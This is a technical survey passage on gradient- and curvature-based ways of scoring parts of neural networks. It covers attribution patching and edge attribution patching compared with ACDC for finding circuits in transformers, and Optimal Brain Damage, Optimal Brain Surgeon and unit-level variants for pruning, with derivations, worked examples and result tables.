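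Nanda tested attribution patching on GPT-2 small using indirect object identification, the task about Mary and John. The estimates matched activation patching well for the outputs of heads, the parts inside a head and most whole layers. They also recovered the broad outline of the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand. The evidence is mainly scatter plots for one task in one small model, and Nanda describes the project as incomplete.

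### Where Nanda found that it fails

The estimates were bad for patches of the whole residual stream. The team had expected them to be almost perfect near the last layer, where only a normalisation and a linear map separate the stream from the logits, but the normalisation made the estimates inaccurate. For example, suppose that the stream is the vector (1, 0), that the normalisation scales every vector to length 1, and that the metric is the first coordinate of the result. Slightly changing the stream's length has no effect after rescaling, so the metric's slope in that direction is zero. The slope in the perpendicular direction is also zero, because the metric is already at its maximum. The first-order estimate is therefore that the metric stays at 1 when (0, 1) replaces the whole stream, but it actually falls to 0.

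Attribution patching's other clear failure was on GPT-2 small's first feed-forward layer. Nanda thinks this layer works as an extension of the table that turns each token into a vector. A point halfway between two tokens' vectors corresponds to no token, so we have little reason to expect the model to respond smoothly along the line between them.

Saturation is more worrying because it can hide an important unit. If an attention weight is almost 0 before the patch and almost 1 after it, the slope at the start is close to zero, and so is the estimate. If instead the patch moves a unit into a flat region, the estimate is too high. Nanda worries less about this second error, since one can actually patch the top-scoring units and discard the false alarms, whereas nobody checks a unit that scored zero. Nanda therefore recommends the method for generating hypotheses, not for confirming them. Kramár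 and colleagues later designed corrections for some of the missed units.

Backup heads take over when another head fails. Nanda found that their reactions roughly cancel over the full step from one prompt to the other but are strongly nonlinear in between, so the slope at the start can be large even when the measured effect is close to zero. The first-order estimate is then inaccurate, but it helps researchers notice heads that the exact measurement would miss.

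At a later hackathon, Aaquib Syed, Can Rager, Lucy Farnik and Rusheb Shah built a prototype, *arena hackathon attribution patching*, that selected every head whose score passed a threshold. At a low threshold, it selected 33 heads, including 18 of the 26 in the circuit that people had found by hand. Five of the eight it missed were backup heads. The prototype took its gradients on the clean prompt, where the main heads are working and the backup heads contribute little. At a higher threshold, it selected 15 heads, all of them in that circuit.

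### Scoring connections

A list of important heads doesn't show which head passes information to which, so researchers also score edges, the connections between parts of the model. Each part's input from the residual stream is the sum of all the earlier outputs, and an edge is one earlier part's contribution to one later part's input. Patching an edge changes that contribution without changing what the earlier part sends to any other part. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, even without counting each prompt position separately.

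Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the first-order estimate to all the edges at once. They call the method edge attribution patching. For an edge that carries the value $e$ into a part whose total input is $v$, the score is

$$\Delta_e L = (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\mathsf T}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}} = (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\mathsf T}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_{\text{clean}}}$$

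where $L$ is the metric. The second step holds because $v$ is a sum that includes $e$, so nudging $e$ has the same effect as nudging $v$. The score is the change in the sender's output times the slope at the receiver's input. Backpropagation already computes that slope for every receiver, so one backward pass is still enough.

In the earlier example, suppose that only two later parts read the head's output, and that the slopes at their inputs are (0.3, 0, 0.1) and (0.3, −0.2, 0.8). The head's change was (−2, 2, 0), so the edges score −0.6 and −1.0. These scores add up to the head's score of −1.6 and show that most of its effect goes through the second part.

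Syed and colleagues take the absolute value of each score, average over many pairs of prompts, sort the edges and keep the top $k$. They use the absolute value to keep edges that work against the right answer. The pruning papers by Molchanov and colleagues and by Michel and colleagues used it instead because it improved the ranking.

The metric can't be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the clean run. That divergence is never negative and is zero at the clean run, so the clean run is a minimum and every slope there is zero. The loss in the two-gate network had the same problem. Syed and colleagues instead use metrics such as logit differences.

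### The comparison with a greedy search

Edge attribution patching was meant to improve on ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy and colleagues had introduced a few months before. ACDC starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output. At each part, it replaces the incoming edges one at a time with their corrupted values and runs the model. If the divergence from the full model's output rises by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. Because it tests each edge with the previously removed edges still missing, ACDC partly accounts for how edges work together, whereas edge attribution patching scores every edge with the rest of the model intact. ACDC needs at least one forward pass per edge.

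The test was to recover circuits that people had already worked out by hand, on three tasks:

- **Indirect object identification:** complete the sentence about Mary and John with the name of the recipient.
- **Greater-Than:** complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17.
- **Docstring:** predict the next argument name in the description of a Python function.

GPT-2 small does the first two tasks, and a small four-layer model does the third. Conmy and colleagues had shown that ACDC could do well on such a test. On Greater-Than, ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges, all of which were in the circuit that researchers had identified by hand.

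Syed and colleagues compared rankings of edges by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the human circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge from outside it. A perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one about 0.5. Edge attribution patching had the highest AUC on indirect object identification and Greater-Than, while ACDC did better on Docstring. On indirect object identification, only six edges from outside the human circuit scored above 0.25 in absolute value.

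Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on the same tasks in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, with whole heads as the units. ACDC often took hours and was no more accurate on any task. The first-order method was about as fast as their own, which takes seconds. Their method splits each activation algebraically into a relevant and an irrelevant part. It reached an average area of 0.97 and scored slightly higher than the first-order method on two of the three tasks.

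It is surprising that an approximation to patching beat a search that really patches, especially since the approximation was not a good one. On Docstring, estimated and measured edge effects had an $R^2$ of 0.27, a correlation of about 0.52. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, and Syed and colleagues conclude that the estimates are about twice as large as the true effects. The slope alone doesn't show this, because a weak correlation also flattens the line. Together, the correlation and slope imply that the estimates and measurements had almost the same spread, so the estimates were mostly scattered rather than inflated.

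The estimates for a few edges were far too high. Syed and colleagues gradually moved these edges from their clean values to their corrupted ones and saw the metric change quickly at first, then level off or reverse. All of these edges started at the model's token and position vectors, where Nanda had expected the method to do badly.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) says the result is good despite the weak correlation because finding a circuit depends more on ranking the edges correctly than on estimating the exact sizes of their effects. Pruners rely on the same argument. The circuits identified by humans are also an imperfect standard. Conmy and colleagues warn that these circuits probably include unnecessary edges and leave out important ones.

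ACDC does better when the test doesn't depend on circuits that people identified. *InterpBench* (2024) compared the methods on transformers with known circuits. A randomly chosen ACDC result had a larger area under the curve than a randomly chosen edge attribution patching result about 91% of the time. That figure fell to 55.5%, almost no advantage, against a version of edge attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

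Bhaskar and colleagues instead measured the divergence between a circuit's output and the full model's, where a lower value means a closer match. They used a harder version of indirect object identification with 30 sentence patterns and kept about 3.4% of the edges. They also tested their own method, edge pruning, which puts a gate on every edge to mix the clean and corrupted values, as above, and trains the gates by gradient descent. All runs used the same type of graphics card.

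| Method | Time, 200 examples | Divergence | Time, 100,000 examples | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 18,783 s | 0.92 | too slow to run | |
| Edge attribution patching | 21 s | 3.47 | 12,260 s | 3.78 |
| Edge pruning | 2,756 s | 0.25 | 3,042 s | 0.20 |

Edge attribution patching was about 900 times as fast as ACDC, but its circuit was much worse. Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of 0.69, so neither ACDC nor the first-order scores found a usable circuit of this size. On Greater-Than, the first-order scores did better than ACDC when very few edges remained. Edge pruning also uses first derivatives, but it recomputes them after every small change to the gates, so its scores reflect which other edges are already closed.

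Run times vary a lot with the set-up. The hackathon prototype took 4.1 seconds to find heads, while ACDC took eight minutes on a faster GPU. Part of ACDC's slowness comes from its original code, and the post *how to do patching fast* describes a more efficient implementation. Even with faster code, ACDC needs more runs as the number of edges grows, unlike edge attribution patching.

The title of Syed and colleagues' paper, "Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery", overstates the result. Their method recovers the circuits that humans identified about as well as ACDC does, in a tiny fraction of the time, but the circuits it selects can be less faithful to the model. They recommend discarding most of the edges with first-order scores, then searching the rest with ACDC. On the Docstring task, this worked better than first-order scores alone.

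### Current uses

Researchers still use attribution patching to narrow down which parts of a model to examine. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses it to find the attention heads that drive learned features in models that handle both images and text. The features come from sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to break activations into interpretable parts. For features that respond to where objects are, the scores usually peaked in the middle layers, and some of the same heads appeared for several related spatial relations. The paper uses these results to justify its choice of layers for steering the model. Nanda had suggested using a metric inside the model, as this paper does, because a shorter path from unit to metric contains fewer nonlinear steps.

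Circuit tracing, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses first derivatives to connect features. It replaces a model's feed-forward layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a trained substitute whose units are learned features, and holds the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values on the prompt. One feature's direct effect on another's input is then exactly linear, so the derivative gives it without error. But *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) points out that such substitutes often fail to reproduce the original activations and may not compute the answer the way the model does.

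Wu and Barez work on the original model instead and look for the circuit behind its answer to a single question. They use the averaged-gradient version of edge attribution patching, which did best on the MIB benchmark. When they applied it directly to astronomy questions in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they had to keep about 100,000 of the model's 387,000 edges before the circuit did better than randomly chosen edges. Averaging the gradient over more points didn't help. They attribute the problem to noisy gradients and to the combined effects of edges. Averaging scores over a whole dataset removes most of the noise, but scoring edges one at a time misses their combined effects. Circuits found from paraphrases of a question often worked where the circuit from the original wording failed, so Wu and Barez sampled many candidate circuits and kept the best. On a broad set of exam questions, circuits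 with 1.3% of the edges then recovered about 60% of the model's performance on average.

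## The case for second derivatives: Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon

In the two-gate network, both slopes of the loss were zero, but the curvature showed exactly how much removing one unit would raise the loss. Le Cun and colleagues designed Optimal Brain Damage for networks where the slopes are zero, which they took to be the normal state after training. They wanted networks with fewer weights because a network with too many for its training data tends to overfit, learning accidents of the training examples and doing worse on new ones. The simplest way to choose which weights to delete was by size. Le Cun and colleagues wanted a better-justified measure, so they defined a weight's saliency as the rise in training error when one deletes it.

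### From the Taylor series to a saliency

Deleting the weight $w_k$ changes it by $\delta_k = -w_k$. Le Cun and colleagues write the resulting change in the error $E$ as a Taylor series, then make three assumptions that leave only the curvature terms.

The extremal assumption, that training has reached a minimum of the error, removes the gradient term. No curvature can be negative at a minimum, so the method never predicts that a deletion will lower the training error. In *Early Brain Damage*, Tresp, Neuneier and Zimmermann (1996) showed that the prediction is wrong if training stops before the minimum, as it often does.

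The diagonal assumption is that deleting several weights raises the error by the sum of the increases from deleting each one alone. This removes the cross terms, which multiply the changes in two different weights. Those terms are zero when only one weight changes, so the assumption matters only when several change.

The quadratic assumption is that the error is close to a quadratic function of the weights, so the higher-order terms are small. *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances* (2026) objects that setting a weight to zero is often too large a change for this assumption to hold.

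What remains is

$$\Delta E \approx \tfrac12\sum_k h_{kk}\,\delta_k^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s_k = \tfrac12\,h_{kk}\,w_k^2$$

where $s_k$ is the saliency of weight $k$ and $h_{kk}$ is its curvature. A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 100 has a saliency of 0.5, while a weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.1 has a saliency of only 0.05. Sorting by size would delete the 0.1 first and do ten times as much damage. The two rankings are sure to agree only if all the weights have the same curvature.

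### Getting the curvatures from one backward pass

To compute the curvatures, Le Cun and colleagues use a backward pass that closely resembles backpropagation. Take one training example. Let $z_j$ be the output of neuron $j$, let $a_i = \sum_j w_{ij} z_j$ be the total input to neuron $i$, and let $z_i = f(a_i)$. The weight $w_{ij}$ affects the error only through $a_i$, and increasing the weight by 1 increases $a_i$ by $z_j$. Therefore

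$$\frac{\partial^2 E}{\partial w_{ij}^2} = z_j^2\,\frac{\partial^2 E}{\partial a_i^2}$$

This reduces the problem to finding one curvature per neuron. For an output neuron with target $d_i$ and squared error, it is

$$\frac{\partial^2 E}{\partial a_i^2} = 2f'(a_i)^2 - 2(d_i - z_i)\,f''(a_i)$$

For a neuron in an earlier layer, one computes it from the neurons $l$ that receive its output:

$$\frac{\partial^2 E}{\partial a_i^2} \approx f'(a_i)^2\sum_l w_{li}^2\,\frac{\partial^2 E}{\partial a_l^2} \;+\; f''(a_i)\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial z_i}$$

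The pass has the same structure as the one for the gradient, except that the weights are squared, and it takes a similar amount of computation. One then averages the curvatures over the training set. Dropping the terms with $f''$ guarantees that no estimated curvature is negative.

The last formula is approximate because it omits the cross terms $\partial^2 E/\partial a_l\,\partial a_m$, which the exact formula sums over all pairs of receiving neurons. As *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) explains, the exact recursion would need the next layer's whole Hessian, so the method passes back only a diagonal substitute. Because the cross terms link neurons rather than the deleted weights, omitting them can make the saliency wrong even when only one weight is deleted.

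For example, suppose that a neuron with output $x = 1$ feeds two linear neurons, $p = x$ and $q = x$, whose average is the network's output. With a target of 1, the loss is $(1 - p/2 - q/2)^2$, as in the two-gate network, and its curvature is 1/2 for both $p$ and $q$. The recursion adds these to get a curvature of 1 for $x$. But as a function of $x$ the loss is $(1-x)^2$, whose curvature is 2, because the cross terms between $p$ and $q$ contribute another 1.

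Elsayed, Farrahi and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Scalable Hessian Diagonal Approximations for Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how large the cross terms are in a network with four hidden layers of 128 neurons that classifies handwritten characters. For each layer, they computed the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the neurons' inputs and divided the norm of its diagonal by the norm of the whole matrix. This ratio is 1 if there are no cross terms, and it was 0.09 for a random matrix. Before training, it was between 0.89 and 0.94. Training lowered it in three of the four layers, in one of them to 0.54, and raised it to 0.98 in the last. Elsayed and colleagues still consider the diagonal dominant, but at 0.54 it accounts for only about 30% of the matrix's sum of squares. The diagonal approximation is therefore weaker in some layers after training, which is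 when people prune.

### The digit network

Optimal Brain Damage trains the network, computes the saliencies, permanently sets some of the lowest-scoring weights to zero, and repeats the cycle. Le Cun and colleagues tried this on a network that reads postal-code digits. It had about 100,000 connections but only 2,578 parameters, because many connections shared a weight. They computed a shared weight's curvature by adding up the curvatures of its connections, which again leaves out the cross terms between them. They used about 9,300 training examples and 3,350 test examples.

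Deleting parameters by saliency raised the training error significantly less than deleting them by size. Random deletion raised it too much to plot on the same graph. "Optimal Brain Damage" cites skeletonization but does not compare its own method with it.

Le Cun and colleagues also checked the predictions by comparing the total saliency of the deleted parameters with the actual error. The two agreed well until about 800 parameters, or 30%, were gone, after which the actual error was higher than predicted. They explain that the procedure had by then reached larger weights, for which the higher-order terms matter more, and that the neglected cross terms grow faster than the curvature terms. Deleting 800 weights involves 800 curvature terms but 319,600 cross terms, one for each pair of weights.

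With retraining, the network could lose about 1,500 parameters, or 60%, with almost no change in training or test error. So the method remained useful well beyond the point where its predictions failed, although much of this may be due to the retraining. Le Cun and colleagues do not report how many parameters they could have removed by deleting the smallest first, with the same retraining.

They had also used the saliencies to redesign an earlier digit network with 10,000 parameters. When they charted its saliencies, they were surprised that several large groups of parameters were expendable. They removed the entire second-to-last layer, which halved the number of parameters. The squared error increased tenfold on the training set and by 50% on the test set, yet the network misclassified slightly fewer test digits. They concluded that squared error was not the best objective for the task.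 Even a perfect prediction of the training error would therefore have been a poor guide to how well the smaller network classified digits.

### Letting the other weights adjust

When Optimal Brain Damage scores a weight, it assumes that all the others stay fixed. Hassibi and Stork instead asked how much the error would rise if the remaining weights were adjusted to best compensate for the weight's removal. The answer depends on the cross terms, because they describe how a change in one weight can offset a change in another.

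Let $\delta$ be the vector of changes to all the weights, and let $e_q$ be the vector with a 1 in position $q$ and zeros elsewhere. To delete weight $q$, we look for the $\delta$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T}H\,\delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad e_q^{\mathsf T}\delta + w_q = 0$$

The condition makes weight $q$ end at zero and leaves the others free. The standard tool for a minimum under a condition is a Lagrangian, which adds the condition to the objective with an unknown multiplier $\lambda$:

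$$\mathcal L = \tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T}H\,\delta + \lambda\,(e_q^{\mathsf T}\delta + w_q)$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $\delta$ is zero, so $H\delta = -\lambda e_q$ and $\delta = -\lambda H^{-1}e_q$. Putting this into the condition gives $\lambda = w_q/[H^{-1}]_{qq}$, where $[H^{-1}]_{qq}$ is the $q$-th diagonal entry of the inverse Hessian. The change in the weights and the resulting rise in error are then

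$$\delta = -\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1}e_q, \qquad L_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}$$

Here $L_q$ is the new saliency, and column $q$ of the inverse Hessian determines how much each of the other weights changes. If the Hessian is diagonal, the other weights don't change, $1/[H^{-1}]_{qq}$ equals $h_{qq}$, and the saliency reduces to that of Optimal Brain Damage. In general, $L_q$ can't be larger than $\tfrac12 h_{qq}w_q^2$, because the minimisation allows the other weights to stay unchanged.

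Optimal Brain Surgeon deletes the weight with the smallest saliency $L_q$, adjusts all the others by $\delta$, recomputes the inverse Hessian and repeats. It stops when even the smallest $L_q$ is no longer small compared with the network's error. Unlike Optimal Brain Damage, it doesn't need retraining after each deletion.

### Building the inverse in one pass

Inverting a table with millions of entries looked hopeless, so Hassibi and Stork found a way to build the inverse directly from the training examples. For a network with one output and an error of half the mean squared difference between target and output, the Hessian has two parts. One contains only first derivatives of the output, and the other multiplies the output's second derivatives by the remaining difference from the target. After training, this difference is small, so they drop the second part. For $P$ training examples, this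 leaves

$$H = \frac1P\sum_{k=1}^{P} X_k X_k^{\mathsf T}$$

where $X_k$ is the gradient of the network's output on example $k$ with respect to all the weights. Each example adds one simple term to the Hessian, and a standard formula gives the matching change in the inverse:

$$H_{k+1}^{-1} = H_k^{-1} - \frac{H_k^{-1}X_{k+1}X_{k+1}^{\mathsf T}H_k^{-1}}{P + X_{k+1}^{\mathsf T}H_k^{-1}X_{k+1}}, \qquad H_0 = \alpha I$$

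Here $I$ is the identity matrix. One pass through the $P$ examples gives $H_P^{-1}$, the inverse used to compute the saliencies. With $n$ weights, the computation grows as $Pn^2$, the same as for building the Hessian itself. This was still too much computation for large networks.

The small constant $\alpha$, between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-4}$, is needed because the Hessian usually has no inverse before much pruning has been done. The recursion computes the inverse of $H + \alpha I$ instead. Adding $\alpha I$ amounts to a small penalty on large weight changes, which also helps keep the quadratic approximation valid. Hassibi and Stork found that the exact value of $\alpha$ hardly mattered.

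They had another reason for dropping the part that depends on the remaining error. Some of that error comes from noise in the training data, and they argued that keeping that part would make each pruning step fit the noise again.

### The two-gate network again

In the two-gate network, suppose that the method may change both gates as if they were weights. All four entries of the Hessian are 1/2, and the matrix has no inverse, because raising $a$ and lowering $b$ by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. With damping, it becomes

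$$H + \alpha I = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12+\alpha & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12+\alpha \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \big[(H+\alpha I)^{-1}\big]_{aa} = \frac{\tfrac12+\alpha}{\alpha(1+\alpha)}$$

Both gates start at 1, so removing $a$ has the saliency and changes $b$ by the amount

$$L_a = \frac{\alpha(1+\alpha)}{1+2\alpha} \approx \alpha, \qquad \delta_b = \frac{1}{1+2\alpha} \approx 1$$

With $\alpha = 0.0001$, the saliency is about 0.0001, and $b$ rises from 1 to 1.9998. The output is then 0.9999, and the actual loss is $10^{-8}$. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the saliency goes to zero because the remaining unit doubles its contribution and fully replaces the missing one.

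Optimal Brain Damage gives the same removal a saliency of 1/4, which is correct if $b$ stays at 1. The near-zero score is more useful for pruning, since retraining would let $b$ adjust anyway. It is less useful to an interpretability researcher who wants to know what a unit does in the current network, because a unit that supplies half of the output scores almost zero.

Unit $b$ also starts with a saliency near zero, although the network needs at least one of the two units, so Optimal Brain Surgeon recomputes everything after each deletion. Once $a$ is gone and $b$ is about 2, the loss is $(1-b/2)^2$, its curvature is 1/2, and the saliency of $b$ is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\cdot 2^2 = 1$, which is the true loss with both units removed.

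### XOR, the MONK's problems and NETtalk

Hassibi and Stork first tested Optimal Brain Surgeon on XOR, a task where the output must be on only when exactly one of two inputs is on. They trained a network with nine weights until it made no errors, then compared which weight would be deleted by weight size, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon. Each method picked a different weight. After Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted its weight and adjusted the others, the network still solved XOR perfectly without retraining. After either other deletion, no amount of further training by gradient descent could bring the error back to zero. When they repeated the test from other starting weights, the other methods sometimes deleted the right weight, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time.

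The MONK's problems are three benchmark classification tasks. The first follows a simple logical rule. Hassibi and Stork started from the networks that had beaten all other approaches on these tasks in an extensive competition. Those networks had been trained with weight decay, which already pushes unneeded weights towards zero.

| Problem | Weights before | Weights after | Test accuracy before and after |
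|---|---|---|---|
| MONK-1 | 58 | 14 | 100% |
| MONK-2 | 39 | 15 | 100% |
| MONK-3 | 39 | 4 | 97.2% |

Optimal Brain Surgeon reached these sizes without retraining. Hassibi and Stork, like Mozer and Smolensky, hoped that pruning would also make networks understandable. They thought the pruned networks were simple enough for other methods to recover the rules behind the data.

The largest test of Optimal Brain Surgeon was on NETtalk, a network that learns to pronounce written English. The original NETtalk had 18,000 weights, but the experiment started with a smaller version that had 5,546 weights and a test error of 5,259. Optimal Brain Surgeon pruned this network to 2,438 weights and, after retraining, pruned it again to 1,560. The final test error was 4,701, 11% lower than before pruning. Retraining contributed to this result, and the paper gives no figure for Optimal Brain Damage on the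 same network.

### Are real Hessians diagonal?

Hassibi and Stork blame the failures of Optimal Brain Damage on its assumption that the Hessian is diagonal. They write that, to their surprise, the Hessian was strongly non-diagonal in every problem they investigated, and that many cross terms were about as large as the diagonal terms. This does not contradict the measurements by Elsayed and colleagues, who took second derivatives with respect to neurons' inputs rather than weights. Two weights into the same neuron affect the error through the same total input, so a strong cross term between them is expected.

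However, the XOR result doesn't show that Optimal Brain Damage misjudged the immediate damage. Deleting a single weight and leaving the others unchanged multiplies the cross terms by zero, so an exact curvature gives the right damage to second order. But its score doesn't measure how well the other weights could compensate, and in a network with only nine weights, deleting one that the others can't replace ruins the network. Larger networks have more weights to spare, and the digit network recovered from losing 60% of its parameters.

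In *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, a follow-up to the original paper, Hassibi, Stork and colleagues (1993) compared the two methods directly. One test used a noisy artificial task with two overlapping classes and a network of 64 weights. Optimal Brain Damage retrained the network for 60 passes through the data after every deletion, while Optimal Brain Surgeon only made its own adjustments. The training errors were about equal at first, then Optimal Brain Surgeon's was lower until it had removed 24 weights. At that point it began to do badly, perhaps because the quadratic approximation was no longer accurate. Retraining should have helped Optimal Brain Damage, so its higher training error is good evidence that it had chosen worse weights to delete.

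On new examples, the difference was larger. Optimal Brain Surgeon's test error fell steadily until 22 weights were gone, while Optimal Brain Damage's moved erratically and on average went up. Hassibi and colleagues think this happened because retraining made the network relearn the noise in the training data. The gap in test error therefore reflects differences between the complete procedures, and we can't tell how much of it comes from the choice of weights.

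They found the same pattern in a practical application, a network with 65 weights that controls a voltage in a photocopier. The network's error before pruning was 0.0124. With 34 weights left, the error was 0.012 after Optimal Brain Surgeon and 0.023 after Optimal Brain Damage with retraining. These results favour the full Hessian, but they come from the inventors of Optimal Brain Surgeon and from very small networks.

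### From weights to units

Both methods score individual weights, which is often not what people want. *EigenDamage* (Wang, Grosse and colleagues, 2019) points out that deleting scattered weights leaves every layer the same size, so the network runs no faster without special hardware or software. A list of weights also doesn't show an interpretability researcher which neurons or heads matter.

One can get a score for a unit by adding up the saliencies of its outgoing weights. Leray and Gallinari (2000), in *De l'utilisation d'OBD pour la sélection de variables*, describe a method called Optimal Cell Damage that does this to choose which inputs a network needs:

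$$S_i = \tfrac12\sum_{j\,\in\,\mathrm{out}(i)} h_{jj}\,w_j^2$$

where $\mathrm{out}(i)$ is the set of weights that leave unit $i$. The original method deletes all the lowest-scoring inputs whose scores add up to less than a threshold. Leray and Gallinari warn that this can discard useful inputs, since having many inputs with low scores doesn't mean that the network can do without all of them. They prefer to delete one input at a time and retrain.

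One can instead return to the gate and expand the error in that single variable. A gate $\alpha_i$ on the unit's output multiplies all of its outgoing weights at once, so by the chain rule the gate's curvature is $\sum_{j,k} w_j w_k h_{jk}$. At a minimum, closing the gate from 1 to 0 gives

$$S_i^{\text{gate}} = \tfrac12\sum_{j,k\,\in\,\mathrm{out}(i)} w_j\,w_k\,h_{jk} = \tfrac12\sum_j h_{jj}\,w_j^2 \;+\; \tfrac12\sum_{j\neq k} w_j\,w_k\,h_{jk}$$

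A unit's gate score is the sum of its weights' saliencies plus the cross terms between those weights. It still ignores the cross terms between different units, as Optimal Brain Damage ignores those between different weights.

The difference can be large. If the neuron from earlier that feeds $p$ and $q$ has an outgoing weight of 1 to each, each weight has a saliency of 1/4, and the sum is 1/2. The gate score is 1, which is the true loss when the neuron is removed. If the weight to $q$ is instead −1 and another part of the network supplies the correct output, the neuron's two effects cancel, and removing it changes nothing. The gate score is correctly 0, but the sum of the saliencies is still 1/2. Mozer and Smolensky had given such cancellation as a reason not to judge units by their weights, and taking curvature into account doesn't solve the problem.

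In image networks, Wang and colleagues compared the plain sum with a score that includes the cross terms within a filter, the group of weights that produces one channel. For both scores, they replaced the Hessian with the Fisher matrix, the average outer product of per-example gradients, to keep the computation manageable. They removed 90% of the filters from three networks that sort small photographs into 100 classes, then retrained the networks.

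| Network | Accuracy before pruning | Sum of weight scores | With cross terms in the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 73.3% | 58.1% | 60.7% |
| ResNet32 | 78.2% | 59.5% | 62.4% |
| PreResNet29 | 75.7% | 36.4% | 34.3% |

The cross terms helped in two networks and hurt in the third. In the two where they helped, the pruned network needed less computation but kept somewhat more weights, so the gain is hard to attribute to the score alone. When Wang and colleagues removed only 60% of the filters, the two scores gave almost equal results for VGG19 and ResNet32.

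Several later methods expand the loss directly in the gates. *Faster gaze prediction with dense networks and Fisher pruning* (2018) and *Group Fisher Pruning for Practical Network Compression* (2021) put gates on channels, and *A Fast Post-Training Pruning Framework for Transformers* (2022) puts them on attention heads and on filters in the feed-forward layers. All three use the Fisher matrix, whose diagonal entry for a gate is the gate's squared slope, averaged over examples. That slope is the product of output and gradient from skeletonization. Molchanov and colleagues and Michel and colleagues average its absolute value, while these three methods average its square, so for units this second-order score uses the same derivatives as a common first-order score.

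Optimal Brain Surgeon also has a version for units. Stahlberger and Riedmiller (1996), in *Fast Network Pruning and Feature Extraction Using the Unit-OBS Algorithm*, require all of a unit's outgoing weights to become zero together and let the remaining weights adjust. If $w_u$ is the vector of those outgoing weights and $[H^{-1}]_{uu}$ is the block of the inverse Hessian that belongs to them, the predicted rise in error is

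$$\Delta E_u = \tfrac12\,w_u^{\mathsf T}\big([H^{-1}]_{uu}\big)^{-1}w_u$$

For a single weight, this reduces to Hassibi and Stork's formula. In principle, any group of weights can be scored this way, but the number of possible groups is enormous. Considering only the outgoing weights of each unit leaves one group per unit. A single inverse is then enough to delete a whole unit instead of one weight.

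Stahlberger and Riedmiller tested this on a network that sorted patients into three classes using 21 thyroid measurements. They pruned the same network in three ways, removing individual weights, units, or units and then weights.

| Pruning | Weights | Inputs | Hidden units | Time | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 316 | 21 | 10 | | 98.4% |
| Single weights | 28 | 8 | 7 | 511 min | 98.5% |
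| Units | 41 | 7 | 2 | 76 min | 98.4% |
| Units, then weights | 24 | 7 | 2 | 137 min | 98.5% |

Deleting individual weights removed 91% of them but left seven hidden units, although two were enough for the task. On MONK-1, Stahlberger and Riedmiller pruned units and then weights, which left 14 weights and five inputs. Hassibi and Stork's Optimal Brain Surgeon had also left 14 weights, but with six inputs. The MONK-1 rule is that two attributes must match or a third must have a certain value, and Stahlberger and Riedmiller found it easier to see in their network than in the one Optimal Brain Surgeon produced.

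## Whether the gradient says anything in a trained network

Le Cun and colleagues dropped the gradient on the grounds that training had already brought it to zero, while skeletonization and attribution patching use only the gradient. If a trained network were at a minimum, first-order scores computed from the average training loss would be zero for every unit, but such scores have often ranked the units of trained networks well.

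### The slope of a gate at a minimum

The argument for dropping the gradient concerns weights, and a gate is not a weight. Training never adjusts it, so one might hope that its slope survives. To see why it doesn't, write the total input to neuron $j$ as $a_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\,\alpha_i\,o_i$. At $\alpha_i = 1$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial \alpha_i} = \sum_j w_{ji}\,o_i\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial a_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial w_{ji}} = o_i\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial a_j}$$

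and therefore

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial \alpha_i} = \sum_j w_{ji}\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_{ji}}$$

Closing the gate slightly has the same effect as shrinking all the unit's outgoing weights by the same proportion. This holds for each example, so it also holds for the average. If the average gradient is zero for every weight, the average slope of every gate is zero too, however important the unit is.

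Weight decay adds a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum w^2$ to the error, so training settles where $\partial E/\partial w = -\lambda w$. Substituting this into the last equation gives an estimated relevance of $\lambda\sum_j w_{ji}^2$. The estimate is no longer zero, but it ranks units by the size of their outgoing weights, which is the measure Mozer and Smolensky wanted to replace.

Large networks often don't reach a minimum. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) reports negative curvatures in deep trained networks, which would be impossible at a minimum. Optimal Brain Damage did badly when the researchers used it to prune ResNet-18, an image network, without retraining. They attribute this to the negative curvatures, which give some units negative scores, so the method deletes those units first.

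The average slope also depends on which data it is averaged over. Even at an exact minimum of the loss on all the training data, the average slope on one part of the data, such as Python code, can be far from zero if the slope on the rest cancels it. A first-order score for a narrow task can therefore work in a fully trained general model.

### The rule and the exception

Mozer and Smolensky encountered the vanishing slope in their network where one hidden unit handles a rule that covers 15 of the 16 possible inputs and another handles the exception. They estimated the relevance of both units with two error functions and averaged the results over 100 runs.

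| Error function | Rule unit | Exception unit |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.029 | 0.033 |
| Absolute | 1.49 | 0.17 |

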